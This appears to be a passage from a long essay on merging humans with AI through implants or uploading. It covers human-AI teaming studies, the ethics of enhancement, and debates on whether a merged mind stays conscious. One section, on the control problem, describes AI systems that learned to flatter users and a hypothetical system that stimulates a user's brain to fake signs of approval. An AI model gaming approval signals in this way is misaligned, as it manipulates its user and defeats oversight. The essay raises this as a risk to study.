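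The formula assumes that the two never work at the same time and that the task stays the same size. The second assumption often fails for managers, because an hour of their decisions can direct a thousand hours of other people's work. The solicitor could likewise spend her five hours directing a hundred cases instead of one. This seems the most promising way for her to stay involved, but it requires good delegation, not an implant, and she would have to trust work she has no time to read.

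The solicitor's five hours may still be well worth the wait if she catches mistakes that the AI would have missed.

### Do people and AI work better together?

For a while, chess players had good evidence that humans could keep up with AI by working with it. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, some tournaments let humans team up with computers, and in 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner has little to add.

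Experiments in other fields have found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to do best when the humans were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a human tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This is a problem for the strategic argument, which is that humans should merge with AI because AI will be better than they are.

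Most of those experiments used AI that is now obsolete, and some of the newer results are encouraging. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, gave 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble real product-development problems. Individuals with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two-person teams without it. This shows that AI helps people, but the experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show whether people improve on what AI produces by itself.

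A medical experiment compared language models working alone with people using them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. The models, working directly from the descriptions, named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked.

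Information got lost between the person and the machine because participants often left out symptoms, not knowing which ones mattered, and failed to recognise good suggestions when the model made them. A faster link would not fix either mistake, though a model that asked better questions might. The models were from 2024, so newer ones may well ask them.

Experienced users do not always benefit either. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced software developers do 246 tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the original group were about 18% faster with newer AI tools, although the margin of error included no gain. Many had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the true benefit was probably larger. Even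 a much larger benefit would fall well short of a seventeenfold speed-up.

### Can implants keep pace with AI?

Neuralink's latest cursor record is only about 40% above the 8.0 bits per second it reported for Arbaugh in 2024. METR's January report found that the length of task AI could handle had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from other organisations are closer to four months. These measures are not directly comparable, and speech implants have improved much faster than cursor control, but the difference in pace is still large.

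Neuralink had only 12 users by September 2025, according to Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026* (2026), though the number has more than doubled since. Surgical trials are slow because researchers must follow each patient for months or years to learn whether an implant is safe. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would increase about 500-fold during a three-year trial.

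The implant is only a link, so the AI at the other end can improve overnight. That would give the merged person a better AI, but her brain would be no faster, so she would just move down the rows of the table above.

### Would a connection make the AI's aims safe?

Even if a merged person kept up with AI, she would help humanity only if her AI part shared human aims. Teslarati quotes Musk as suggesting that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem", which is the problem of making an AI do what its makers want when it is more capable than they are. Strad, a newcomer to the subject, explains the intuition behind this hope on the Effective Altruism Forum. If an AI were part of us, its motives would be tied to ours more closely than programming could achieve. Strad admits that this is speculation.

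An AI that became part of a person would not necessarily share that person's interests. A tumour grows from a person's own cells and can still kill them. Altman's essay gives a milder example. He says the merge has already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and he admits that he finds the algorithms very hard to resist. Those algorithms serve goals set by their makers. If that is what early merging looks like, a closer connection has so far changed people's aims more than the AI's.

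A brain link could make an AI safer only if the AI learned something from it, which it might well do. Jiang mentions that implants can pick up error signals, which the brain produces when something has gone wrong. An assistant could use these signals to detect that it had misunderstood a request. But people produce them only once they recognise a mistake. If the solicitor doesn't understand a plan well enough to see its flaw, her brain won't produce an error signal for the implant to pick up.

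A link that could also write to the brain would create a new danger. Developers often train AI systems to produce responses that people approve of, and some systems have learned to flatter their users as a result. If a system had learned to seek signs of approval in the solicitor's brain, stimulating the brain to produce them might be easier than earning them. The system's makers could rule this out only if they had already solved a good part of the control problem.

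A person who gained superhuman abilities by merging with AI might serve her own interests well and everyone else's badly. Axios reports that Musk's answer is to democratise intelligence so that nobody has a monopoly on it. That would guard against a single tyrant, but it would also give these abilities to people who want to do harm.

### Could enhanced humans make AI safe first?

The most persuasive case for enhancement is that enhanced people would work out how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone built it, rather than try to compete with it. Bostrom gives a reason to think that greater intelligence would help safety more than it would speed up AI development. Engineers can make AI more capable by trial and error, but safety depends more on foresight and careful reasoning because they might not get a second attempt after a mistake in controlling a superintelligence.

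Uploaded researchers could help even more. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. Amdahl's law would not limit its speed, because it would have no slow biological part. An accurate copy would also start with human values, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably into an AI from scratch.

Bostrom himself saw serious problems with this route. Someone with partial knowledge of how the brain works might build a brain-like AI before anyone managed a faithful upload, and that AI could have strange aims. Even if uploads came first, they would face a second dangerous transition when somebody built an AI that surpassed them.

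The strategy also depends on AI developers waiting, because uploading a human brain remains far off and a child whose parents selected the embryo for intelligence today would not start a research career until the late 2040s. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, have favoured making humans smarter in the meantime. A halt lasting decades would remove most of the urgency behind merging, since there would be no superhuman AI to keep up with. But someone would still have to solve the safety problem before the halt was lifted, and smarter people would be useful for that work.

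## What would the best outcome look like, and would it be good?

Some people might want to merge with AI because life would be better afterwards, even if merging didn't help them keep up with AI or control it. Philosophers have mostly debated this as a question about human enhancement in general, and much of their work predates today's AI. Merging would be one way to reach the life they describe, alongside drugs and gene therapy.

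### A 170th birthday

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) describes such a life in stages. At first a minor knee complaint clears up, and the person can follow difficult arguments and recall names when she needs them. She gives up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band and work on a novel. Much later she celebrates her 170th birthday, feeling stronger than ever. She and her friends speak a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts and feelings that nobody alive today could have. They play a game that combines dance, humour and art in virtual reality, and she works for a large voluntary organisation that reduces the suffering of wild animals.

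This covers most of what advocates hope for. She has a longer healthy life, greater understanding, richer feelings and closer communication with her friends. She still takes part in something that matters, because the animals need her organisation's help.

Bostrom thinks even the early steps improve her life "by any reasonable criteria". But she stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football and finds new friends with more serious interests. Many reasonable people would count that change as a loss.

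### Bostrom's case for wanting it

Bostrom defines a posthuman as anyone with at least one "general central capacity" far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. His three capacities are staying healthy and active, thinking well, and enjoying life and responding to it appropriately. This definition is broader than the usual one, since an otherwise ordinary person who stayed fit until 150 would qualify.

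He wants to show that some posthuman lives would be very good, and also that most people alive now could benefit from becoming posthuman. These are different claims. The composer Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary Joe Bloggs, but turning Bloggs into Haydn would do Bloggs no good if it ended him. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People already want more health, understanding and emotional capacity, and work hard to get them.
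2. The people best placed to judge a further gain, because they already have the most, tend to want it too.
3. It would be a strange coincidence if gains stopped being worthwhile exactly where the present human range ends.
4. So some posthuman lives would probably be very good.
5. Someone could become posthuman while remaining the same person and keeping her most important commitments.
6. So becoming posthuman could be good for most people.

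For the first premise, Bostrom points to car airbags, medical research and education. People's statements about long life are less consistent than their behavior. In one survey, only 27% said they would like to live to 100 or older, but 64% said reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that people give a culturally approved answer when the question is idle and a more honest one when it is framed as a practical choice.

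For the second premise, he cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% were unwilling to give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health. These patients know more about life at that age than younger people, who may think it hardly worth having. His evidence on thinking is weaker. He has observed that musically gifted people work harder at improving their music than unmusical people do, but he admits in a footnote that they may have become gifted because they cared more to begin with.

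The third premise extends the argument beyond the human range. Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports vast plains, lakes and forests, and it seems reasonable to expect something valuable out there. Posthumans would likewise have a far larger range of possible lives, so it would be surprising if the best ones were all within human reach. However, a larger range also includes more bad lives. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be horrible, and knowing that the range is larger doesn't help anyone find the good ones.

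He supports the fifth premise by comparing the change to growing up. A child's mind changes enormously, and nobody thinks this is bad for the child. He thinks the comparison works best if the change is gradual, the person freely chooses each step, and she keeps her memories, her relationships and the use of her old abilities. He also allows for exceptions. For example, becoming posthuman might be bad for Mr Bloggs if he is devoted to Mrs Bloggs and she desperately wants him not to do it.

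Bostrom doesn't offer this as a proof. He sets aside whether anyone could make posthumans, what it would cost and what it would do to society. He also assumes that posthumans would live among others like them, in a society that gives them roughly as many opportunities as ours gives us.

### The reversal test

Many people feel that human abilities are about right. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that this often reflects status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price, about 60% of each group preferred what they already had, and fewer than 6% chose what the other group had.

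Their test applies when someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad overall. That person must then consider whether lowering it would be good. Suppose a safe implant would let everyone remember 10% more, and one of the solicitor's colleagues thinks this would leave people worse off. Would he welcome an implant that made everyone remember 10% less? If he rejects both, he must think that human memory happens to be at its best level, or at least better than at any nearby level, and he should give a reason for thinking so.

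He might say that evolution has already found the best level. Bostrom and Ord reply that evolution favoured whatever helped people reproduce on the savanna, which didn't require modern skills such as reading contracts. He might instead point to the cost of change, which is sometimes a good answer. For example, making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. He might also cite unknown risks, although greater intelligence could help people deal with other risks, such as pandemics.

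Bostrom and Ord take account of all these considerations at once with a story about a poisoned water supply. Nobody can remove the poison, which will cause everyone mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the harm, and surely people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than people were before the disaster. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this. But if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it is hard to see why using the therapy would have been bad if there had never been any poison.

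The main difficulty is that the test works best for small changes, but advocates of merging have large ones in mind. Suppose a person's memory is x times today's level and its value to her is x(3 − x).

| Memory (x) | Value to her |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.89 |
| 1 (today) | 2.00 |
| 1.1 | 2.09 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0 |

Here the test works for a 10% change, because a little more memory helps and a little less hurts. But doubling her memory would gain her nothing, and tripling it would be a disaster. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. In another footnote, they suggest repeating the poison story many times and asking when people should start refusing the therapy. In the table, they should refuse once x reaches 1.5. People would find that point only by going slowly and noticing when further gains stopped helping.

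Replying to Bostrom and Ord, Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way the two overlook, and that their reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they think. The test also has less force against people who would welcome a change in the opposite direction. For example, someone who opposes brain implants and thinks people already rely too much on their phones passes it easily.

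### Agar: losing touch with what we value

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts many moderate enhancements, but in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he opposes radical enhancement, which would raise important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He argues that it would cut people off from the experiences and achievements they value.

Agar distinguishes the value of what an ability gets us from the value of exercising it. If the solicitor only wants to travel 26 miles, faster is better, so a car is better than running. If she wants to run a marathon, her reasons include the months of training, the pacing and the struggle over the last few miles. An enhancement that took half an hour off her time would preserve all of this. One that let her finish in ten minutes would be a wonderful way to travel, but it would take away what she trained for.

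He makes a similar point about watching other people. We can relate to a human runner partly because we can imagine what she is going through, which we can't do with a motorcycle, even though it is much faster. If someone's abilities became great enough, she might be unable to relate like this to ordinary people, including the person she used to be. Her first big case and her old friendships might come to seem as trivial as the quarrels of toddlers.

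Bostrom had already answered a version of this objection, arguing that people who have learned to appreciate Schoenberg's difficult music can still enjoy folk songs, and that posthumans who found the old challenges too easy could take on harder ones. Bostrom and Ord ask us to imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or most of the other things that make us glad to have our minds.

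Agar can agree that our lives are good for us and still ask what reason the *Australopithecus* had to want them, given what it cared about. A child who grows up also leaves many interests behind, but adults guide her towards a life that they know and value, and the first posthumans would have no such guides. I don't think this makes radical enhancement a mistake for everyone, since some people value discovery more than anything they would leave behind.

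His objection also applies much less to health than to thinking. Another fifty healthy years would give the solicitor more time for marathons without changing what it is like to run one. But if the AI part of her mind produces a legal argument that she can't follow, she benefits from winning without the satisfaction of working the argument out herself.

### Sandel: treating life as a gift

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, raised a different worry in a 2004 magazine essay and a book, *The Case against Perfection* (2007). He thinks the drive to enhance ourselves and our children expresses a wish to master everything, and leaves too little room for appreciating what we did not make. His main example is parents who select their children's traits. Good parents, he argues, are "open to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May, and love the child they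 get.

Sandel expects the loss of this attitude to damage humility, responsibility and solidarity. People who know their talents are partly luck have some reason to share the rewards with the less lucky. If everyone could choose their abilities, the successful might feel they had earned everything, and the rest might get the blame for choosing badly. A solicitor who turned down an implant and then missed a clause in a contract would have to explain why she had turned it down.

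This argument applies less well to an adult who chooses to merge than to parents, since she imposes nothing on a child. But Sandel also complains that enhancement changes people to fit the world when they could be changing the world to suit imperfect people. That complaint applies directly to the solicitor if she gets an implant because her firm now expects the output of someone who has one.

Bostrom's paper addresses only whether being posthuman could be good, not what a desire to become posthuman expresses. That is a reasonable limit, but it means the paper does not answer Sandel's argument. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) responds more directly that some of nature's gifts, such as cancer and dementia, are poisoned, and that we are right to refuse them. Sandel would agree about cancer, because he thinks medicine restores the natural abilities he wants people to appreciate.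 But he then needs a firm line between therapy and enhancement, and slowing ageing is hard to classify as either.

I think Sandel has identified a real drawback, but I find it hard to believe that it outweighs decades of healthy life. Someone can also improve her mind and still be grateful for it.

### Danaher's cyborg utopia

Most of these arguments concern a single person's life. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher, who teaches law at the University of Galway, asks what kind of society people should aim for once machines do most of the work. He thinks paid work is bad for most people and welcomes its decline. He worries more about machines taking over other activities, because people could end up with no important part in discovering things or solving problems.

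A cyborg combines an organism with technology, and in a cyborg utopia people would upgrade themselves to stay involved. Vector's review of *Automation and Utopia* describes this as a way for humans to remain valuable members of the economy. Danaher makes a surprisingly conservative argument for enhancement in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, which is that it may be essential for keeping the values on which people's lives now rest. If we value finding cures and proving theorems ourselves, and machines are about to take over that work, we might have to change our bodies to keep our values. Cyborgs could also explore places where ordinary humans can't survive, such as other planets.

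If people upgrade themselves to stay useful to employers, they preserve the system of paid work that Danaher wants to end, and they may have to upgrade again whenever a competitor does. They also become dependent on whoever maintains their parts. And because the technology is so immature, the cyborg utopia offers little to people who might lose their role in the next ten years.

Danaher ends up preferring what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to games and other activities with low stakes outside the activity. Some of these could take place in computer simulations, but a chess club would also count. I find this easier to accept for work than for discovery. A scientist who learned that her laboratory was a game, and that machines had already cured the disease she was studying, would probably feel she had lost something.

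### Should people fuse their minds?

Closer communication is part of the best case, and in its extreme form several people become one mind. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* distinguishes two ways this could happen. People have rational unity to the extent that they share beliefs, desires and intentions, as a close couple or a good team sometimes do. They have phenomenological unity to the extent that they share experiences, so that when one burns a hand, the others feel it too. At the extreme, the individuals dissolve into the group and nobody can recover them as separate people.

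Danaher and Petersen argue that even this extreme could be desirable. They note that moral views have changed enormously. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have accepted slavery and thought women should have fewer legal rights than men. He was badly wrong, so they conclude that we should be open to the possibility that our attachment to individuals is also mistaken. They then appeal to intimacy, impartiality and meaning, which people already recognise as good. Impartiality might come more easily, for example, because someone who felt a stranger's toothache as her own would hardly need persuading that it mattered.

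Ending slavery and giving women equal rights both protected individuals from groups that had treated them as less than full persons. If most moral progress has protected individuals in this way, it is little reason to dissolve individuals into a group.

Danaher returned to the question with the philosopher Sven Nyholm in *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (Danaher and Nyholm 2021). Nyholm mostly sets aside whether the technology could work and asks whether the idea makes sense and would be good. He draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that our values support one another and that we can't understand any of them alone. If Dworkin was right, people could not give up their separateness and expect everything else they value to stay the same. Intimacy, for example, is valuable partly because another person chose to share thoughts she could have kept to herself, whereas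 two fused people would know everything about each other without either having chosen to share it.

According to a note to the exchange, fusing minds may be what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that we can't rationally evaluate until we have had it. That would undermine confident rejection as much as confident enthusiasm. It also suggests starting with partial links that people can end, such as sharing one sensation for an hour. A merger that dissolves the individuals can't be tried this way, because nobody would be left to decide to end it.

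### What if nothing needs doing?

The woman celebrating her 170th birthday still has useful work to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what happens if people don't, because everything has gone well, technology has reached its limits and machines can do any task better than they can.

Losing paid work would be the smaller part of the problem. People exercise to stay healthy, study to learn things and look after their children because the children need it. If a pill gave them all the benefits of exercise, a device put knowledge straight into their heads and a robot was a better parent, much of what they do outside work would lose its practical point too. Bostrom assumed in 2008 that posthuman society would offer opportunities much like ours, but by 2024 he was asking what would be left without those opportunities.

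He thinks quite a lot would be. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole by hand. Social ties and traditions would also leave some tasks that only a particular person can do. If a woman wants her father at her wedding, for example, a robot can't take his place.

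Merging could ease the problem if the human part of a merged mind contributed something the AI lacked. It could also be valuable for letting people understand discoveries they did not help make. But to keep up with AI, a person would have to do less and less of the work, so merging would not keep her useful for long unless her judgement remained valuable enough to justify waiting for it.

It could also make things worse. The solicitor likes crosswords and can leave her phone in another room while she does one. If the answer came into her mind as soon as she read the clue, there would be no puzzle. An off switch would help. She would know she was choosing the slow way, but so does anyone who climbs a mountain that has a cable car. A merger so deep that she couldn't switch it off would take away even these small difficulties she chooses for herself.

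### What a best case requires

A merger would need to meet at least five conditions to count as a best case for the person who goes through it:

- She survives. Otherwise the good life belongs to someone else, as Haydn's would have done if Bloggs had turned into him.
- She is conscious afterwards, since the richest experiences are worth nothing to her if nobody has them.
- She governs her own life.
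- She can leave, and get back to a life that she would recognise.
- She was free to refuse, which means that refusing would not have cost her the means to live a decent life.

Self-government matters partly because Bostrom's argument relies on the judgement of people who already have a capacity, much as we might trust a 90-year-old about life at 90. That is reasonable as long as gaining the capacity doesn't corrupt their judgement. But if the AI part of a merged person's mind could alter what she wanted, she might sincerely say she had never been happier, and that would be no evidence that merging had been good for her.

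A device that changed her desires could also remove any wish to leave, so the option to leave is only useful if she still governs herself. Even then, she might stay despite regretting having merged, because giving up a greatly enlarged mind might feel like agreeing to brain damage.

Requiring an exit would hold merging to a stricter standard than many other choices, such as having a child, which nobody can undo. The ability to turn back matters more for the first people to merge because they would have nobody to ask what it is like, whereas prospective parents can talk to millions of parents, some of whom will answer frankly. It might matter less once many people had merged.

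This condition is in tension with the hopes for the best case. The woman on her 170th birthday has a mind far beyond what an app or today's implants could provide, so reaching a life like hers through AI would probably require replacing brain tissue or uploading, which are the hardest steps to reverse.

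## Would a merged mind still be conscious?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1974 that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. By this definition, a bat is probably conscious and a stone probably isn't. Intelligence is about what a system can do, so a merged mind could in principle be highly intelligent and feel nothing. If that happened to the woman who hoped to celebrate her 170th birthday, she would not experience the party, even if her guests couldn't tell.

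The two shallower forms of merger hardly raise this problem. The solicitor's assistant runs on a company's servers, and a BCI leaves nearly all of her brain working as before, so she would stay conscious whether or not the AI was. She might not experience the AI's share of the thinking, though, and an answer could come to her as a forgotten name sometimes does. Gradual replacement and uploading are more worrying because artificial parts would have to take over the functions of living tissue, and nobody knows whether they can produce experience. An artificial hippocampus falls in between, since it replaces one region and leaves the rest.

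### Swapping neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that artificial parts would keep a person conscious comes from David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers who proposed the extended mind. It concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts: how many parts there are, what states each can be in, and how each part's state depends on the others and on outside signals. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system would do or say, but it leaves out what the parts are made of.

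He assumes the opposite and tries to show that it leads somewhere implausible:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of someone's brain, with the same functional organisation, would have no experience.
2. Surgeons could get from the person to the copy in tiny steps, each time replacing one more neuron with a chip that turns the same inputs into the same outputs.
3. Every part does the same job throughout, so the person's behaviour never changes.
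4. Experience is there at the start and gone at the end, so it must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
5. Both are very hard to believe.
6. So the silicon copy would probably be conscious after all.

If experience vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron would take a person from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing. The surgeons could then switch the experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers objects that the known laws of nature contain no jumps like this, and that any cut-off would be arbitrary.

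Chalmers illustrates the other possibility by imagining Joe, who is halfway through the process. Joe tells his friends how bright the players' red and yellow uniforms are, but he sees only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise, but he hears only a distant rumble. He isn't lying, and he reasons as well as before, yet he is wrong about nearly all of his experience. Chalmers thinks we have good reason to doubt that a rational, conscious being could be so out of touch with its own experience.

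The philosopher John Searle imagined a more frightening case, in which the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that this realisation would be a new belief, and that nothing in the patient's head could hold it, because the remaining neurons work exactly as before and the chips do exactly what the neurons they replaced did.

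This argument doesn't show that the silicon person's red would look the same as before. Chalmers addresses that question with a second thought experiment, in which a switch flips control between a piece of brain and its silicon double. If the two produced different colours, the colours the person saw would change with every flip, but the person would never notice. He once considered this the stronger argument but has since changed his mind.

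He also extends the first argument to stranger systems, including a single worker who does every neuron's job in turn and keeps written records. If he is right about that, an upload on a computer could be conscious too, provided the program preserved the brain's causal organisation.

### Which step do critics reject?

Some critics doubt that a chip could do a neuron's whole job. The neuroscientist Anil Seth reviews several of their arguments in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that replacing living parts would inevitably change how the brain works and how the person behaves, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and precise timing all influence neurons. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that drifts freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would have to detect it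 in too many places to be feasible. Some of a neuron's pulses may also help maintain the cell, since a 2023 study found that some protect it from a build-up of damaging chemicals.

Chalmers replies that his principle applies only to systems with the same functional organisation, so if silicon can't match a neuron, a silicon brain doesn't test the principle. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't much help a customer at the clinic, because real chips would only approximate neurons and the argument doesn't show what would happen to her experience in that case.

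Other critics accept that the chips could work perfectly and say that Joe is possible. Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the brain's material, replacing that material would affect experience, and the person need not notice. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's further complaint that Joe is hardly healthy if his awareness of his own experience has failed completely. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that the patients in such cases have impaired reasoning, while Joe doesn't.

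Mogensen prefers to deny that Joe ever has faded experiences. Suppose someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. If a vivid experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, Joe's pattern could likewise stay the same while it gradually becomes unclear whether it still counts as *brain* activity. It is then unclear whether he is having the vivid experience, but it is never true that he is having a dim one, so he never mistakes a dim experience for a vivid one.

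This has two drawbacks. It allows borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also treats experience as a whole that can't be lost one part at a time. Otherwise, replacing all the visual neurons first could leave a man who heard the crowd but saw nothing, and never noticed. But Chalmers never claimed to have a proof. He argued that his opponents could keep their view only by accepting something implausible, and Mogensen has made their position look less implausible.

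### Does consciousness need a living body?

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather. But a computer that plays chess really does play it, at least in a sense. Even if we built a perfect simulation of the brain, we would not know whether it was conscious or only simulated consciousness, as the forecasting computer simulates rain.

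Seth's argument that it is more like rain starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. What we consciously perceive is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals. Many of these guesses are about the body, and their main purpose is to keep it alive, for instance by keeping its chemistry within safe limits. Seth thinks moods and emotions are what this regulation feels like. Cells also regulate themselves, continually rebuilding their own material, which computers don't do. He concludes that it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is.

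On this view, a silicon part would pass on signals but play no part in keeping the body alive. One small part might make little difference to experience, but the person would presumably lose more of it as chips replaced more of her brain, and the theory doesn't specify how much living tissue she needs. An upload to an ordinary computer would probably not be conscious. Seth doesn't insist that the parts be carbon-based, however, and artificial ones that maintained themselves as cells do might keep her conscious.

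Even if human feelings exist to serve the body, it doesn't follow that only living things can have feelings. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that it's not always clear which property computers are supposed to lack, or why that property matters. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, writes that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks relying so heavily on prediction is probably a mistake.

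### Does it depend on how the hardware works?

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, also denies that performing the right functions is enough for consciousness, but it doesn't require life. It assigns every physical system a number, Φ (phi), which roughly measures how much the system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. A network with loops can have a high Φ, while one that only passes signals forward has a Φ of zero, even if both give the same answers.

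Under the theory, consciousness depends on a machine's physical structure, not the program it runs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a present-day computer would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure between them, whatever software it ran. According to *Consciousness* (2014), a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". But a silicon brain whose physical structure closely matched a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

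A customer who believed integrated information theory (IIT) should therefore ask how the chips connect to one another. Under that theory, if the clinic later moved the chips' work to a central processor to save money, she could lose all experience and still say she was happy with the service.

| View | One silicon part in a living brain | A whole brain of chips, connected as the neurons were | A brain simulation on an ordinary computer |
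|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | No change, if the part does the same job | Conscious, if the chips do the whole job | Conscious, if it keeps the causal organisation |
| Seth | Some loss is possible | Doubtful, unless the parts are in some sense alive | Probably not conscious |
| IIT | Depends on how the part physically affects its neighbours | Conscious, if the physical structure is close enough | Little or no experience |

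IIT is very controversial, and in 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. Its defenders must also accept that someone can talk sensibly about her experiences without having any, which is even stranger than Joe's case.

### Could someone check from the inside?

Susan Schneider, who invented the imaginary clinic, worries that chips may be the wrong material for consciousness. If so, she told Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, consciousness might be "a sort of design ceiling" on how far people could enhance themselves. Those who wanted to stay conscious would then be at a disadvantage against rivals who didn't mind losing it. She notes that the chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter for life, so they might matter for experience too. She also points out that people do many skilled things without consciousness, such as driving a familiar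 route, so perhaps chips would do all of a person's thinking that way.

Schneider's chip test is meant to find out whether chips can support consciousness without first settling which theory of consciousness is right. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe the procedure in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Surgeons suppress one small area of the brain and let a chip take over. The person then examines her own experience. If, for example, part of her visual field is missing, she says so and the surgeons stop. If everything seems the same, they move on to the next area. If they replace the whole brain without any reported loss, they conclude that the chips support consciousness.

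Each area must be smaller than any region that is essential according to a theory, so that losses come in stages she can notice. A single bad result would be weak evidence, because the chip might be faulty. Only a long run of failures would suggest that the problem was silicon itself.

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test relies on reports that Schneider has already given reason to distrust. She would not believe a fully siliconised person who said "I'm still conscious", so they ask why she should believe someone whose brain is nine-tenths silicon. They imagine that one part of the brain handles introspection by sending queries to other regions. If a chip replaces one of those regions and does its job well, it should send back the usual reply, and the person will report no change whether or not their consciousness has changed. They call this an audience problem, because optimists about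 silicon don't need the test and sceptics have no good reason to accept a pass.

The objection is strongest if the chips are perfect, because then the report could never change and everyone would pass. Schneider expects real chips to differ from neurons in their fine detail, which gives the test some chance of detecting a loss. In a condition called blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex may say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet point to objects there more accurately than chance. This is somewhat encouraging, because they report losing the experience even though they keep some of the ability. A report of loss would therefore be a good reason to stop, but a report that all is well is weaker evidence, as Anton syndrome shows.

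### Agar's wager

Customers may have to decide before anyone knows which theory is right. Nicholas Agar, who also opposes radical enhancement for other reasons, argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that uploading would be a bad bet. He modelled the argument on Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God, and called it Searle's Wager because Searle denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind.

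| | Uploads are conscious | Uploads are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| She uploads, destroying her brain | A very long life with a faster mind | Her conscious life ends |
| She stays biological | An ordinary life, plus whatever medicine can add | The same |

Neither choice is better in both columns, so the answer depends on p, the chance that uploading works; U, the number of good years she gets if it does; and S, the number she gets by staying. If a failed upload is worth nothing and every year counts equally, she should upload only if p × U is greater than S, or equivalently, if p is greater than S/U. Suppose a successful upload would give her 1,000 good years.

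| Her situation | Good years if she stays (S) | Chance of success needed to justify uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with medicine like today's | 40 | 4% |
| Healthy, with medicine that greatly extends life | 800 | 80% |
| A month to live | 1/12 | About 0.008%, or 1 in 12,000 |

The first row is a problem for Agar, because even someone who thought Searle was probably right might give uploading a 4% chance of success. He answers that a society able to upload people would probably also have much better medicine, which moves a healthy person towards the second row. She may also care far more about the next 40 years, when her children need her, than about living to 900. If she values a successful upload only twice as highly as the life she already has, she needs a 50% chance of success.

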